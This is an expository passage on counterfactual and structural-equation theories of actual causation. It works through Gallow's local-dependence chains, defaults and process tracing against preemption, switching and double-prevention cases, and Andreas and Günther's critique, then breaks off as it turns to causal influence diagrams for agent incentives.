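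Gallow rejects the smaller model in Sammy's case because it represents Sammy and the donors in the same way, so no theory could distinguish them. But in the assassins' smaller model, the shot still counts as a cause through a chain of local dependence. This is a reasonable ground for treating the two removals differently, but it uses judgements about causes to decide which models are correct. A defender of the Halpern-Pearl definition could also use such judgements to reject the model without the backup.

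McDonald's own rule about omissions doesn't support that move. It requires a model to include a variable that would lie between two others while leaving a direct arrow between them, as Tammy's vote does between Sammy's vote and the bill, but not one that would replace the arrow entirely. When the bullet is in the model, the rule therefore doesn't require the second assassin's shot, because the shot and the bullet together carry all of the first assassin's influence on the death. Someone who wants to include the backup needs a reason beyond the fact that the definition gives the wrong verdict without it.

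## When does a chain of local dependence fail to be causation?

A chain of local dependence leads from the first assassin's shot to the dictator's death, and removing any inessential variable doesn't break it. But a chain can also connect two events when hardly anyone would call the first a cause of the second, as with the smoker who survived his cancer. Causation is *transitive* if, whenever one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first also causes the third. Lewis made causation transitive by defining it in terms of chains, but Hitchcock sees no independent reason to accept transitivity. In most everyday chains, the last event also depends on the first, so dependence already explains why we call the first a cause. A rule about chains matters only when the last event doesn't depend on the first, and in those cases people sometimes call the first event a cause and sometimes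 don't.

### The dog bite

In McDermott's 1995 example, a right-handed terrorist has to press a detonator at noon. A dog bites his right hand, so he presses it with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press the detonator with his left hand, and that caused the explosion, but the bite didn't cause the explosion. In Gallow's milder version, a dog bites Michael's right hand, so he hails a taxi with his left, and the taxi stops.

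Let W be 1 if Michael wants a taxi, D be 1 if the dog bites him, and T be 1 if the taxi stops. Let H be 0 if he doesn't hail the taxi, 1 if he hails it with his right hand, and 2 if he hails it with his left.

- H := W × (1 + D)
- T := 1 if H is more than 0, and 0 otherwise

W and D are both 1, so H = 2 and T = 1. Setting D to 0 in the equation for H gives H = 1, so his use of his left hand locally depends on the bite. Setting H to 0 in the equation for T gives T = 0, so whether the taxi stops locally depends on how he hailed it. But in the whole model, the taxi still stops when D = 0. The example of the clerk with two doors, where the route was inactive by Hitchcock's test, has the same structure.

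We can see what has gone wrong if we state the contrasts:

- H = 2 *rather than 1* depends on D = 1 rather than 0.
- T = 1 rather than 0 depends on H = 2 *rather than 0*.

Michael would have used his right hand if he had not been bitten, and the taxi would have driven on if he had not hailed it. Neither counterfactual specifies what would have happened if he had used his right hand, in which case the taxi would have stopped.

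Following Cei Maslen and Jonathan Schaffer, Gallow requires each variable in a chain to keep the same contrast when it is the effect in one step and the cause in the next. No single contrast for H makes both steps hold here. If it is 1, the second step fails, because the taxi stops for either hand. If it is 0, the first step fails, because a man who wants a taxi hails it whether or not a dog has bitten him.

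When every variable has only two values, each has only one possible contrast, so the contrasts always match. The requirement therefore keeps the assassins' chain, but it also can't exclude any other chain of two-valued variables. Gallow reports that Schaffer expects contrasts to deal with every counterexample to Lewis's chains. Gallow replies that this claims too much in structural equation models, though Schaffer has an answer in his own, different framework.

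Even for the dog bite, the repair works only if the hail is a single variable. Michael could have raised both hands, so we might give each hand its own variable, with L for the left and R for the right:

- L := W and D
- R := W and not D
- T := L or R

Now L = 1, R = 0 and T = 1. L locally depends on D, and T locally depends on L, because the taxi doesn't stop if L is 0 while R is held at 0. All the contrasts match, so the bite is again connected to the taxi's stopping.

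### The switch

With W fixed at 1, these equations also describe the lever that sends a train down one of two tracks to the same station. There too, a chain of local dependence connects the lever to the train's arrival, although the train would have arrived anyway.

One answer, as we saw, is that if there is only one train, the two tracks should be a single variable. Gallow (2022), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, has an electrical version that makes this answer harder to rely on. A power cord splits into a left wire and a right wire, and both lead to the same light. A switch with two positions determines which wire can carry current. In the morning, Filipa moves the switch from right to left. In the evening, Phoebe turns on the power and the light comes on. Let S be 1 if the switch is set to the left, P be 1 if the power is on, L and R be 1 if the left and right wires carry current, and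 I be 1 if the light is on:

- L := S and P
- R := P and not S
- I := L or R

S and P are both 1, so L = 1, R = 0 and I = 1. Phoebe can take credit for the light, but Filipa can take credit only for which wire carried the current. Yet the chain from the switch through the left wire to the light passes the local test at every step. At the last step, the test compares the actual situation with one in which neither wire carries current. That situation is possible, since it lasted from the morning until Phoebe turned on the power.

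We could still replace L and R with a single variable whose values are "no current", "right wire" and "left wire". The model would then have the same equations as the taxi model with the three-valued hail, and matching contrasts would break the chain. The requirement gives opposite verdicts on the same switch, depending on whether we represent the wires with one variable or two. Gallow's rules for removing variables don't determine which model to prefer, because we can't get either model by removing a variable from the other.

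### The boulder

A boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker. She sees it and ducks, it passes just over her head, and she survives. Hitchcock credits the example to an early draft of a paper by Ned Hall. Let F be 1 if the boulder falls, D be 1 if she ducks, and H be 1 if it hits her:

- D := F
- H := F and not D

The boulder falls (F = 1), she ducks (D = 1), and it doesn't hit her (H = 0). Her ducking depends on the fall, because setting F to 0 makes D = 0. Her not being hit locally depends on her ducking, because with F held at 1, setting D to 0 makes H = 1. Each variable has two values, so the contrasts match. But the fall didn't cause her survival. If the boulder hadn't fallen, it wouldn't have hit her either.

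Gallow finds the same pattern in the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union's deployment of missiles led the United States to plan an invasion. The plans led Khrushchev to open secret negotiations, which led to a deal that averted war. We don't conclude that deploying the missiles caused the peace. Gallow allows that the crisis might have helped keep the peace for some more complicated reason, but this chain doesn't show that it did. In other cases, tracing such a chain does seem to be enough to show causation. Cold weather stiffened two seals in the space shuttle Challenger's boosters, gas leaked past them and burned a hole in the fuel tank, and the tank exploded. We readily count the cold as a cause of the shuttle's destruction.

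A defender of transitivity could insist that the boulder did cause the hiker to survive and that this only sounds odd. Hitchcock replies that we would then, strangely, be recognising causation in the assassins' case, where the chain is hard to find, and missing it in the boulder case, where the chain is obvious. To find a chain of global dependence in the assassins' case, we have to imagine the bullet vanishing in mid-air after the first assassin has fired. In the boulder case, the middle event is the hiker's ducking, which is already part of the story, and we can easily imagine the hiker failing to duck. This is good evidence that we don't judge causation by looking for chains, but it won't persuade someone who is willing to overrule those judgements.

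Hitchcock's own test gives the expected answer in the model above. The route through the ducking is inactive because there is no variable off the route to hold fixed, and whether the boulder hits her doesn't depend on whether it falls. The direct route is also inactive, because with D held at 1 the boulder misses her whether or not it falls.

This result depends on the direct arrow. Suppose we add a variable B for whether the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head, with B := F and H := B and not D. To test the route through her ducking, we hold B at 1. If we then set F to 0, she doesn't duck, but the boulder is still a metre away and hits her. The route is now active, so the boulder counts as a cause of her survival. Hitchcock can exclude B because he says a model should leave out possibilities we consider too remote, such as a boulder that arrives without having fallen. But B is inessential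 by Gallow's rules, so if both models are correct, the verdict again changes when we remove an inessential variable.

### The same equations, different verdicts

The assassins, the hiker and the light can all have these equations:

- D := C
- B := not C
- E := B or D

The assassin model leaves out A, and the light model assumes that the power is on. The table shows what the actual values stand for in each case.

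| Actual value | Assassins | Hiker | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | The first assassin fires | The boulder falls | The switch is set to the left |
| D = 1 | Her bullet is in flight | The hiker ducks | The left wire carries current |
| B = 0 | The second assassin doesn't fire | The boulder's path isn't clear of danger: it is heading for her | The right wire carries no current |
| E = 1 | The dictator dies | The hiker survives | The light is on |
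| Usual verdict | C = 1 caused E = 1 | C = 1 did not cause E = 1 | C = 1 did not cause E = 1 |

In every column, a chain of local dependence runs through D with matching contrasts, and E doesn't globally depend on C. A theory that uses only equations and values must therefore classify all three cases the same way.

Hall made this point with two networks of neurons. One is the familiar case of preemption. In the other, which he calls a *short circuit*, C fires and stimulates B, which threatens to make E fire. C also stimulates D, which stops E from firing. Another neuron, A, would also stimulate B if it fired, but it is dormant. If 1 stands for firing throughout, the equations are:

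- E := B and not D
- D := C
- B := A or C

Now let 1 mean *not* firing for A, B and E, while it still means firing for C and D. E fails to fire if B fails to fire or D fires, so its equation becomes E := B or D. B fails to fire only if neither A nor C fires, so its equation becomes B := A and not C. D's equation is still D := C. With A dormant and C firing, A = C = 1. The equations and values are now exactly those of the assassins' model. But C's firing caused E to fire in one network and didn't cause E to stay dormant in the other.

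Two models have the same structure, in Gallow's sense, if we can pair their values one to one so that the equations carry over and actual values are paired with actual values. Such a pairing exists here whether we use 1 for "fires" or for "doesn't fire", since the numbers are only labels. Adding detail won't distinguish the two networks, because each model already has a variable for every neuron.

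One could accept the result and treat the cases alike. According to Gallow, Mackie's and Suppes's theories imply that there is no causation in cases like that of the assassins. Gallow also lists theories by Lewis, Woodward, and Halpern and Pearl that err in the other direction. They imply, for example, that a tornado caused a woman to survive by sending her to the storm cellar. Anyone who wants to keep the usual verdicts must add something to the equations and values, or find fault with one of the models.

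### Default and deviant values

Theorists usually add a distinction between *default* values, which variables have when nothing acts on them, and *deviant* values, which depart from those defaults. A neuron stays dormant unless another neuron stimulates it, so dormancy is its default and firing is deviant. E = 1 therefore stands for a deviant value in the preemption network and a default value in the short circuit.

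The same distinction separates the dictator's death from the hiker's survival. The dictator would have stayed alive if nobody had acted on him, so his death is a deviant value, whereas the hiker just remains in the state she was already in. If a chain shows causation only when it ends in a deviant value, the assassin's shot still counts as a cause of the dictator's death, but the boulder's fall doesn't count as a cause of the hiker's survival, nor smoking as a cause of the smoker's.

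The start of the chain matters too. Suppose the first assassin had decided not to fire. The second would have seen this and killed the dictator, so C = 0, D = 0, B = 1 and E = 1. The second assassin's shot depends on the first assassin not firing, and with D held at 0, the death depends on the second assassin's shot. We again have a chain with matching contrasts, and this time it ends in a death. Yet the first assassin's not firing didn't cause the death, and the dictator would also have died if she had fired. Gallow says this is because the chain starts from a default value.

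Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, replaces the familiar distinction between events and absences with one between default and deviant values. He says the two distinctions often coincide, but not always. Gallow offers some rough tests for telling defaults from departures. A value is probably a default if it is natural to describe it as "nothing happened", or as a state that will persist if left alone. Another test is what we imagine when we suppose that an event didn't happen. If a chef hadn't poisoned the president's dinner, we picture him cooking an ordinary dinner, not shooting the president. But if Ali is standing about doing nothing and we have to suppose that he isn't, no particular alternative comes to mind, which suggests that doing nothing is a default.

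Some variables need their values ordered rather than divided into two groups. Suppose the chef can do nothing, cook an ordinary meal or cook a poisoned one. Gallow ranks doing nothing as the most default, the ordinary meal next and the poisoned meal last.

By these tests, neither position of the light switch is more of a default than the other, since the switch will remain in either one until someone moves it. The chain from its position to the light therefore doesn't start from a departure from a default. It does if the variable is instead whether Filipa *flips* the switch, because flipping it is something that happens and leaving it alone is not. The chain then also ends in a departure if a lit lamp counts as a departure from an unlit one. Gallow's 2018 paper has a neuron version in which both the switching neuron and the last neuron fire. Checking only the two ends doesn't exclude such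 a chain, so Gallow also puts a condition on the variables in between.

### Norms and arbitrary choices

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer, among others, criticize the distinction. One reason to resist it is that "normal" can mean what happens when a thing is left alone, what usually happens, or what ought to happen. Gallow suggests that we could handle another of McDermott's examples by treating wrong acts as deviant and right acts as defaults, but suspects that such cases need more thought. Two people who agree about every equation and every value could then disagree about what caused what because they disagree about what is wrong. Many people think that causation should be settled before questions of right and wrong arise.

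A good reply for neurons is that they stay dormant until something stimulates them, which is a fact about how neurons work and involves no norm. The same reply applies to rocks, switches and many other things that we can leave alone and watch. It is less convincing for a chef or a legislator, since it isn't clear what either would do if nothing acted on them.

Even without norms, the choice of a default may be arbitrary. Gallow concedes that it may depend on what we take for granted. Death is normally a departure from the default, but if we take it for granted that your food is poisoned, death may be the default, since it may be what will happen if nobody intervenes. Likewise, if we take it for granted that a boulder is heading for the hiker, the default is that it hits her, and her survival is the departure. The chain from the boulder then ends in a deviant value, so the explanation of why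 the boulder wasn't a cause no longer works. Gallow sets these complications aside and studies neurons, but admits that no theory of this kind is complete until it independently specifies which values are defaults.

Hitchcock is less troubled by this because he wants a theory to identify the considerations that shape our judgements about particular causes. He suspects that these considerations pull in different directions and that no single coherent concept lies behind the judgements. If people's sense of what is normal influences their causal judgements, the theory should include it. Someone who wants to know what caused what, regardless of how anyone judges it, cannot use this defence.

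Blanchard and Schaffer could also keep the usual verdicts by rejecting one of the matching models as a poor representation of its story. In the examples they discuss, the suspect models include possibilities that we aren't willing to take seriously. Gallow answers that the stories of the poisoned president and the tornado contain no such possibilities. The models are simpler than real assassinations and storms, but we can easily suppose that matters are that simple, and our judgements stay the same when we do. The models of the neuron networks don't simplify anything. If both networks are possible and their models are correct, a critic who wants different verdicts on them will need to find a difference between them other than defaults.

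## Which kind of dependence should a theory of causation use?

If a model includes defaults, a theory can use them to restrict where a chain of dependence starts and ends, and to decide which test each step in the chain must pass. Gallow used defaults for both purposes in 2018, kept local dependence for every step in the 2021 theory, and changed the rules again in 2022.

### The mixed rule

In the 2018 draft, Gallow compares each actual value in a step from parent to child with a contrast. If both actual values are deviant and both contrasts are defaults, the step needs local dependence. Otherwise it needs global dependence. A path from C to E is a *causal path* if we can choose contrasts for its variables that meet three conditions:

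1. Every step passes the test that applies to it, with matching contrasts throughout.
2. The first and last variables have deviant values and default contrasts.
3. If a variable on the path also influences a later one by a separate route, both of them have deviant values and default contrasts.

Gallow calls the variable where the separate route leaves the path a *departure variable* and the one where it rejoins a *return variable*. On the path from the first assassin's shot through her bullet to the death, the shot is a departure variable, because it also affects whether the second assassin fires, and the death is the return variable. Both are deviant, so the path meets the third condition.

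That condition applies only to *active* pairs. To test whether a pair is active, we set the variables between its two members on the path to their contrasts, then set the departure variable to its contrast as well. The pair is active if this second change alters a parent of the return variable that is not on the path. Once the bullet is removed, removing the shot as well makes the second assassin fire, so this pair is active.

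The third condition matters for switches. In one of Gallow's neuron networks, A sends a signal and C determines which way it goes:

- F := A and not C
- B := A and not F
- D := F
- E := B or D

A and C both fire, so F = 0, B = 1, D = 0 and E = 1. If C had stayed dormant, the signal would have reached E through F and D instead, so C's firing seems to have changed only the route. The path from C through F and B to E still meets the first two conditions. F's dormancy depends on C's firing, B's firing depends on F's dormancy, and E's firing locally depends on B's. The path fails only the third condition, because F is dormant and is a departure variable, meaning that it can also reach E through D.

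Model invariance requires something like Gallow's third condition, so the condition isn't just a way to get this case right. A is inessential, so we can remove it, and then we can remove B. This leaves E := not F or D, with D := F and F := not C. The step from F to E now requires global dependence because F has its default value. But E does not depend globally on F, because if F had fired, D would have fired and so would E. Without the third condition, C's firing would therefore be a cause in the full network but not in the smaller one.

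### Preventing and omitting

The mixed rule would be unnecessary if local dependence were enough for every step. Gallow's argument that it isn't starts with a case of prevention. F stimulates E, and either of two other neurons, B and D, can stop E from firing:

- D := C
- B := A and not C
- E := F and not B and not D

A, C and F fire, so D fires, B doesn't, and E stays dormant. If C hadn't fired, B would have stopped E. Gallow thinks we are first tempted to deny that C's firing caused E to stay dormant, but less so when someone asks which of A and C prevented E from firing. A clearly didn't do it alone, so C seems the only candidate. Gallow calls this reasoning compelling but fallacious, because A and C may have jointly prevented E from firing.

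Since intuition doesn't settle the matter, Gallow compares the network with the short circuit, in which C both threatens E's dormancy and removes the threat:

1. In the prevention network, A and F are inessential. Removing them leaves E := not B and not D, with B := not C and D := C.
2. B now has one parent and one child. Removing it leaves E := C and not D, with D := C.
3. In the short circuit, B := A or C, with A dormant. Removing A and then B leaves the same two equations.

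The two smaller models have the same equations, values and defaults. If C's firing didn't cause E's dormancy in the short circuit, then on any model-invariant theory it didn't in the prevention network either. But in that network E's dormancy locally depends on D's firing, and D's firing depends on C's. We can make the dependence on C direct by letting C inhibit E without D in between, which shouldn't change the verdict. Gallow concludes that local dependence isn't enough for causation when the effect is a default.

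A similar argument covers causes that are defaults. Suppose E fires if A or B fires, but when C fires, E fires only if both do. C also stimulates B. A fires and C doesn't, so B stays dormant and E fires. If C had fired with B held dormant, E wouldn't have fired. In the whole network, C's firing would have made B fire too, and E would still have fired. So E's firing depends locally but not globally on C's dormancy. If we put another neuron between C and E, C is no longer in E's equation, and no causal path can start from C's dormancy. Gallow thinks the extra neuron shouldn't matter and therefore denies that the dormancy is a cause in either version. This argument is weaker than the one about prevention, because it assumes that causal paths can't start from defaults.

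### Production and double prevention

In a *productive path*, every variable is deviant, has a default contrast and locally depends on the one before it. Gallow says that C *produces* E when such a path leads from C to E. The first assassin's shot produces the death, because her firing, the bullet's flight and the death are all deviant. People rarely dispute causation in such cases, so production is an attractive candidate for what causation is.

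*Double prevention* is the main obstacle. In a story from Gallow, Dalton disables a museum's security system, which stops the alarm from going off. The alarm would have stopped James from stealing the jewels. Let D be 1 if Dalton disables the system, A be 1 if the alarm sounds and J be 1 if James gets the jewels:

- A := not D
- J := not A

Dalton doesn't produce the theft, because the alarm's silence is a default. But the alarm variable A has one parent and one child, so we can remove it, which leaves J := D. In this model, Dalton produces the theft. Production therefore violates model invariance. Causal paths can have default values in the middle, so they connect Dalton to the theft in both models.

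Gallow cites Schaffer's argument that many ordinary cases of production, such as killing someone by pulling a trigger, turn out to involve double prevention when we include the intermediate steps. If we limited causation to production, whether we counted pulling the trigger as a cause of the death would then depend on how much detail we included about the gun's mechanism.

Gallow makes the same point about double prevention with a backup. In a model with the inessential background removed, E := B or not D, where D := not C and B := A and not C. C fires and keeps D from blocking E, but if C hadn't fired, B would have fired and made E fire despite D. Removing D leaves E := B or C, so the equations are the same as those for Sammy's and Tammy's votes. If Sammy's yes vote caused the bill to pass, then on a model-invariant theory, C's firing caused E to fire.

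### Paths that fork

A theory that requires causation to run along a single path can't account for the case of Tammy the follower. The bill wouldn't have passed if Sammy had voted no. But if we treat voting yes and passing a bill as deviant, every step on the path needs local dependence, and neither the direct path from Sammy's vote to the bill nor the path through Tammy has it at every step.

One remedy would be to accept global dependence between deviant values as well, but the verdict on single paths would then depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose a vote influences the bill only through two followers, who both vote the same way and could each pass it alone. Neither path passes the local test at its last step. If we remove one follower from the model, the vote becomes a parent of the bill, and the direct step from the vote to the bill passes the global test.

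Gallow instead allows causal paths to fork, so a single path can include both Sammy's direct influence on the bill and his influence through Tammy. Changing both votes to no in the bill's equation makes the bill fail, so its passing locally depends on the pair of votes. Since each of those votes depends on Sammy's, his yes vote is a cause of the bill's passing.

The mixed rule is awkward for a group that contains both deviant and default values. Gallow changes all the members of the group but lets only some of the changes spread. If a member is deviant with a default contrast, the other equations still use its actual value. Changes to the remaining members spread through the model as usual. The test is therefore local for some members and global for others.

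### A second way to be a cause

If causation always required a causal path, no default could be a cause or an effect. This fits some judgements. In a story Gallow takes from Sarah McGrath, Bob promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. The plant would have lived if either Bob or Alice's other neighbour, Carlos, had watered it, but hardly anyone says that Carlos killed it. If breaking a promise is deviant and Carlos's inaction is a default, only Bob's failure is a cause.

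On the other hand, it is natural to think that a long causal path consists of shorter ones. If Dalton caused the theft by keeping the alarm silent, then he presumably caused the silence, and the silence caused the theft. Gallow therefore offers a hybrid theory, on which C causes E if a causal path connects them or E globally depends on C. Both conditions are model-invariant, so the hybrid is too. The drawback is that Carlos now counts as a cause of the plant's death. One could also count only some of these cases as causation, such as prevention but not omission. Gallow regards this choice as a free parameter that invariance doesn't settle.

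Even when both events are deviant, global dependence and causal paths do not always coincide. The following railway example is adapted from one of Gallow's neuron examples. A train normally takes an upper track, which a raised drawbridge blocks. Pulling a lever lowers the bridge and also diverts the train to a lower track. Someone pulls the lever, and the train arrives by the lower track. Without the pull, it would have stopped at the bridge.

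The arrival globally depends on the pull. But the path from the pull through the points to the lower track isn't causal. The points are a departure variable, because they also determine whether the train uses the upper track, and neither of their positions is more deviant than the other. (The pair is active, because with the bridge lowered a train on the upper track would arrive.) Gallow sees arguments both for and against counting the pull as a cause. If someone else had lowered the bridge, the pull would only have determined which of two usable routes the train took, and it is odd if the lever-puller becomes a cause by lowering the bridge as well. But if the bridge had stayed up, the pull would clearly have been a cause, and lowering the bridge changed nothing on the lower track.

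### Local dependence in every step

The published theory replaces forking paths with *networks*. Andreas and Günther restate its definition. A network consists of one or more paths from a cause, or a group of causes, to the effect. It is a *causal network* if we can assign contrasts so that:

1. The effect's contrast differs from its actual value.
2. Every other variable after the causes, and the effect itself, has its actual value rather than its contrast because its parents in the network have their actual values rather than their contrasts. The test is local dependence.
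3. Every departure and return variable has a value more deviant than its contrast.

The causes and effect must also be more deviant than their contrasts, and the network must be minimal, meaning no smaller part of it is a causal network. A *productive network* meets the stricter requirement that every variable be more deviant than its contrast.

Only the effect must have a contrast that differs from its actual value. Elsewhere in the network, a variable's contrast may be its actual value, so we can include a variable that could have responded to the change but doesn't.

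For example, suppose D's dormancy allows E to fire, but D could also stimulate E through another neuron, G, if a helper K fired. The equations are G := D and K, and E := not D or G. D and K are dormant, so G = 0 and E = 1. If D fired, G would stay dormant and E would not fire. A network with only the arrow from D to E fails the third condition, because D is a dormant departure variable. So we add the route through G and give G its actual value, 0, as its contrast. No route now leaves the network, and E changes when D does.

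The same device makes the global test unnecessary. Suppose E globally depends on C. We can build a network from all the paths from C to E, and let each variable's contrast be the value it would have if C were changed. Parents outside the network aren't affected by C, so they keep their actual values. The equation for each variable in the network therefore gives its contrast when we put in the contrasts of its parents in the network. E's contrast differs from its actual value because E globally depends on C. There are no departure variables, because the network contains every path, so global dependence is a series of local steps along all of these paths.

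In the drawbridge case, the train isn't on the upper track, and without the pull it still wouldn't cross the bridge. So we can include the crossing in the network, with "no crossing" as both its value and its contrast. On the definition that Andreas and Günther report, the pull is then a cause of the arrival. In general, if a cause and an effect have two possible values each and their actual values are deviant, global dependence is enough for causation, a result that required the hybrid theory in 2018.

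### Tracing a process

In *How to Trace a Causal Process*, Gallow keeps the local test but changes the rules for combining steps. We begin with a change in the cause and work forwards through the variables in order. At each variable, we change all the parents that are already in the process and leave the others at their actual values. If the variable's value changes, we may add that change to the process, and we must add it if the actual value is more deviant than the new one. But once we include a change from a default value, we must include every change that follows from it, until they come together in a single change from a deviant value.

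We can therefore trace a process in two extreme ways. We can include only the deviant values, which gives a *productive process*, or include everything, which gives a *dependence process*. Gallow proves that a dependence process connects C to E if and only if E globally depends on C. We apply the same local test at each step in both kinds of process, and they differ only in which consequences we have to trace.

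The main argument for the new rules uses two games with switches. In the first, Fozzie and Harry win a million dollars if their switches match, and an explosion burns the money if they don't. The switches start mismatched. Fozzie wants the money, so he flips his. Harry, who wants the explosion, sees this and flips his too, and the money burns. If Fozzie hadn't flipped his switch, Harry wouldn't have flipped his, and the money would still have burned.

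In the second game, Kermit and Miss Piggy each have a switch that activates a bomb. If exactly one bomb is active, it explodes and burns the money. Kermit flips his switch, so Miss Piggy leaves hers alone, though she would otherwise have flipped it. Kermit's bomb burns the money. Gallow thinks that Kermit clearly caused the money to burn, and that Fozzie didn't in his game.

Let F be 1 if the first player flips his switch, I be 1 if the money burns, and H be 1 if Harry flips his switch (in the first game) or Kermit's bomb is active (in the second). With P for Miss Piggy's bomb, the equations for the second game are H := F, P := not F, and I := 1 if exactly one of P and H is 1. P has one parent and one child. If we remove P, I is 1 when F and H have the same value and 0 otherwise, which is the equation for the first game. The values and defaults also match, so a theory that lets us remove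 P must treat Kermit and Fozzie alike.

Gallow considers whether intentions mislead us, since Kermit wanted to burn the money and Fozzie didn't. But our judgements seem to stay the same even if Kermit wrongly believes he is saving the money and Fozzie wrongly believes he is burning it. Gallow therefore drops the requirement that removing a variable from the middle of a path never change a verdict.

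The new rules distinguish the two games. For Fozzie, we must include Harry's flip because it is deviant. We then have to test whether the money burns with both flips undone, and it does. For Kermit, Miss Piggy's inactive bomb is a default, so we can leave it out and trace the process through his bomb alone. The new rules keep part of the old requirement, since removing a variable with no parents still never changes a verdict about the others. Adding a variable in the middle of a path can reveal a new cause but can't remove one.

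This also undoes the 2018 argument about prevention, which removed a variable from the middle of a path. Suppose that if Dalton hadn't disabled the security system, an accomplice called Brynn would have cut the power. Then the alarm's silence doesn't globally depend on what Dalton did. But Brynn's inaction is a default, so we can leave it out, and Dalton is a cause of both the silence and the theft.

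| Candidate cause and effect | 2018 causal paths | 2021 causal networks | Process tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assassin's shot, dictator's death | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boulder's fall, hiker's survival | No | No | No |
| Dalton's act, alarm's silence, no backup | No, but yes on the hybrid | No | Yes |
| Dalton's act, alarm's silence, Brynn as backup | No | No | Yes |
| Fozzie's flip, burning of the money | Yes | Yes | No |

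### The closed tunnel

Andreas and Günther, in the comparison they posted in 2025, call the 2021 theory perhaps the most elaborate causal model theory to date. Their first objection to it concerns switches. Paula wants to drive across a mountain chain. She would normally take the tunnel, but it is closed, so she takes the pass. The closure caused her to take the pass, but it didn't cause her to cross the mountains. Let T be 1 if the tunnel is closed, P be 1 if she takes the pass, Q be 1 if she takes the tunnel, and X be 1 if she crosses:

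- P := T
- Q := not T
- X := P or Q

With Q held at 0, the crossing locally depends on her taking the pass. In the network from T through P to X, the closure is the departure variable and the crossing is the return variable. If both are deviant, the network is causal, so the closure caused the crossing.

Rewording the conditions won't remove this problem, because it comes from model invariance. As with the train and the lever, removing the second assassin's aim from the assassins' model leaves a model with the same equations and values as Paula's model, with the first assassin's shot in place of the closure. The defaults also match if staying out of the tunnel is a default. A model-invariant theory that counts the shot as a cause must still do so after the aim is removed, so it must also count the closure as a cause.

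Gallow can answer more easily if the switch has no default position. When Filipa flips the light switch, her flip is deviant, but neither position of the switch is. If we include the position as a variable between her flip and the two wires, it is the departure variable and the path fails the third condition, so her flip didn't cause the light to come on. Gallow's rules don't allow us to remove this variable, because it has two children, so they don't imply that the smaller model is correct. Gallow would still need a reason to reject that model.

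That answer doesn't work for a tunnel whose closed state is deviant. Andreas and Günther point out that it also has a problem with symmetrical switches. If neither position of a switch is more deviant than the other, then on the 2021 theory the switch's position can't cause anything, not even which track a train takes. The hybrid theory avoids this problem because which track the train takes globally depends on the switch's position, while the train's arrival doesn't.

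Another possible answer is to represent Paula's route with one variable, so that the contrasts no longer match. But this needs a reason to prefer one variable to two, as with the light's two wires.

Process tracing offers a more interesting way to avoid calling the closure a cause. If taking the tunnel is Paula's default, as Andreas and Günther say, then not taking it is deviant, so we must include it and test the crossing with both changes made at once. She crosses either way, so the closure isn't a cause. But this argument uses "default" to mean what Paula usually does. If it means what happens when nothing acts on her, then not driving through a tunnel is surely the default, and the closure is a cause again. The 2021 theory gives the same verdict on either meaning, because it ignores the defaults of variables in the middle of a path unless they are departure or return variables.

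### Prevention and joint causes

On the main version of the 2021 theory, a neuron that stops another from firing causes nothing, because the other neuron's dormancy is a default. Andreas and Günther object that preventing an event seems to be just causing it not to happen. They report that Gallow proposes several variants to deal with this, including one that doesn't require causes and effects to be deviant. They recommend a variant that requires only causes to be deviant, so that preventers are causes but not every omission is.

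They also claim that if we drop the requirement for both, the position of a symmetrical switch becomes a cause of the train's arrival. This doesn't seem to follow from their definition. The position is a departure variable for the route along either track, so the third condition still requires it to be more deviant than its contrast. If we include both tracks in the network, the arrival doesn't change.

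Their objection to Gallow is stronger. Gallow suggests that a cause transmits deviant behaviour to its effect. But a preventer's effect is a default, so nothing deviant reaches it. Even double prevention is a poor fit, because Dalton's interference leads to the theft through an alarm that stays silent. If causation required a productive network, which transmits deviance at every step, Dalton wouldn't be a cause.

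Andreas and Günther suggest letting defaults depend on what we take for granted. If we know that a neuron is being stimulated and don't expect anything to stop it, its firing is the default and its dormancy is deviant. Gallow had raised this possibility in 2018 and conceded that it would make a preventer a cause. The change would fix the picture of transmission but make the boulder case a problem again.

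Andreas and Günther find a tension in Gallow's talk of joint causes, which comes partly from minimality. When a neuron fires only if two others do, each of the two is a cause by itself, so the pair doesn't count as a joint cause. Andreas and Günther accept most of the theory's results for such cases. They think Gallow could simply stipulate that causes are members of groups, since "it may be better to have no motivation rather than a questionable one".

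### Removing information instead of changing facts

Andreas and Günther don't ask what would have happened without the cause. In the preliminary definition of their 2022 analysis, an actual event c causes an actual event e if it passes the following test:

1. Keep the equations, but remove information about which events occurred until the model leaves open whether e occurs.
2. Add c by intervention. The model must now imply that e occurs.
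3. Fix any of the actual events or absences by further interventions. The model must still imply that e occurs.

In the case of Sammy's vote, we can remove all the information about who voted how and what the donors wanted. This leaves open whether the bill passes. If we then add that Sammy voted yes, the bill passes, and it still passes when we fix other actual facts.

The donors' readiness passes the second step too. If we know only that they are ready, either Sammy votes yes or Tammy does, so the bill passes. But their readiness fails the third step. When we fix Tammy's vote as no, as it actually was, the bill passes only if Sammy votes yes, and the model no longer determines whether he does. Andreas and Günther later add a condition of "weak difference making" to deal with some kinds of switches.

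The closed tunnel fails at the first step because the equations alone imply that Paula crosses, so removing information can't leave her crossing open. Adding a variable for whether she wants to cross makes it possible to leave her crossing open, but then the tunnel's being closed doesn't imply that she crosses. By contrast, the first assassin's shot implies the death whether or not the second assassin takes aim.

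The cases therefore differ in the background variable, which Gallow's rules allow us to remove. If we remove the second assassin's aim, the remaining equations imply that the dictator dies whatever the first assassin does. Her shot is then no longer a cause on Andreas and Günther's definition. They can distinguish the shot from the closed tunnel, but only by giving up an invariance that Gallow kept even in process tracing, namely that removing a variable without parents never changes a verdict.

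Models with missing information have drawn criticism. Beckers argues that the counterfactual definition Andreas and Günther published in 2021 fails because of their non-standard notion of a causal model, and that they have no viable way to fix it. He is criticizing that definition rather than the 2022 one, but both remove information from a model.

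## How do causal influence diagrams use such tests to describe agents?

Whereas Andreas and Günther's models leave out information about which events occurred, a *causal influence diagram* leaves out the rule by which an agent makes a decision. It is a causal graph with three kinds of node. A *decision node* stands for the agent's choice, a *utility node* for something the agent tries to maximise, and *chance nodes* for everything else. Influence diagrams began as a way to help people make complicated decisions. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used them to work out what an artificial agent would have an incentive to observe or control, for example whether a system that sorts job applications would use the applicants' ethnicity.

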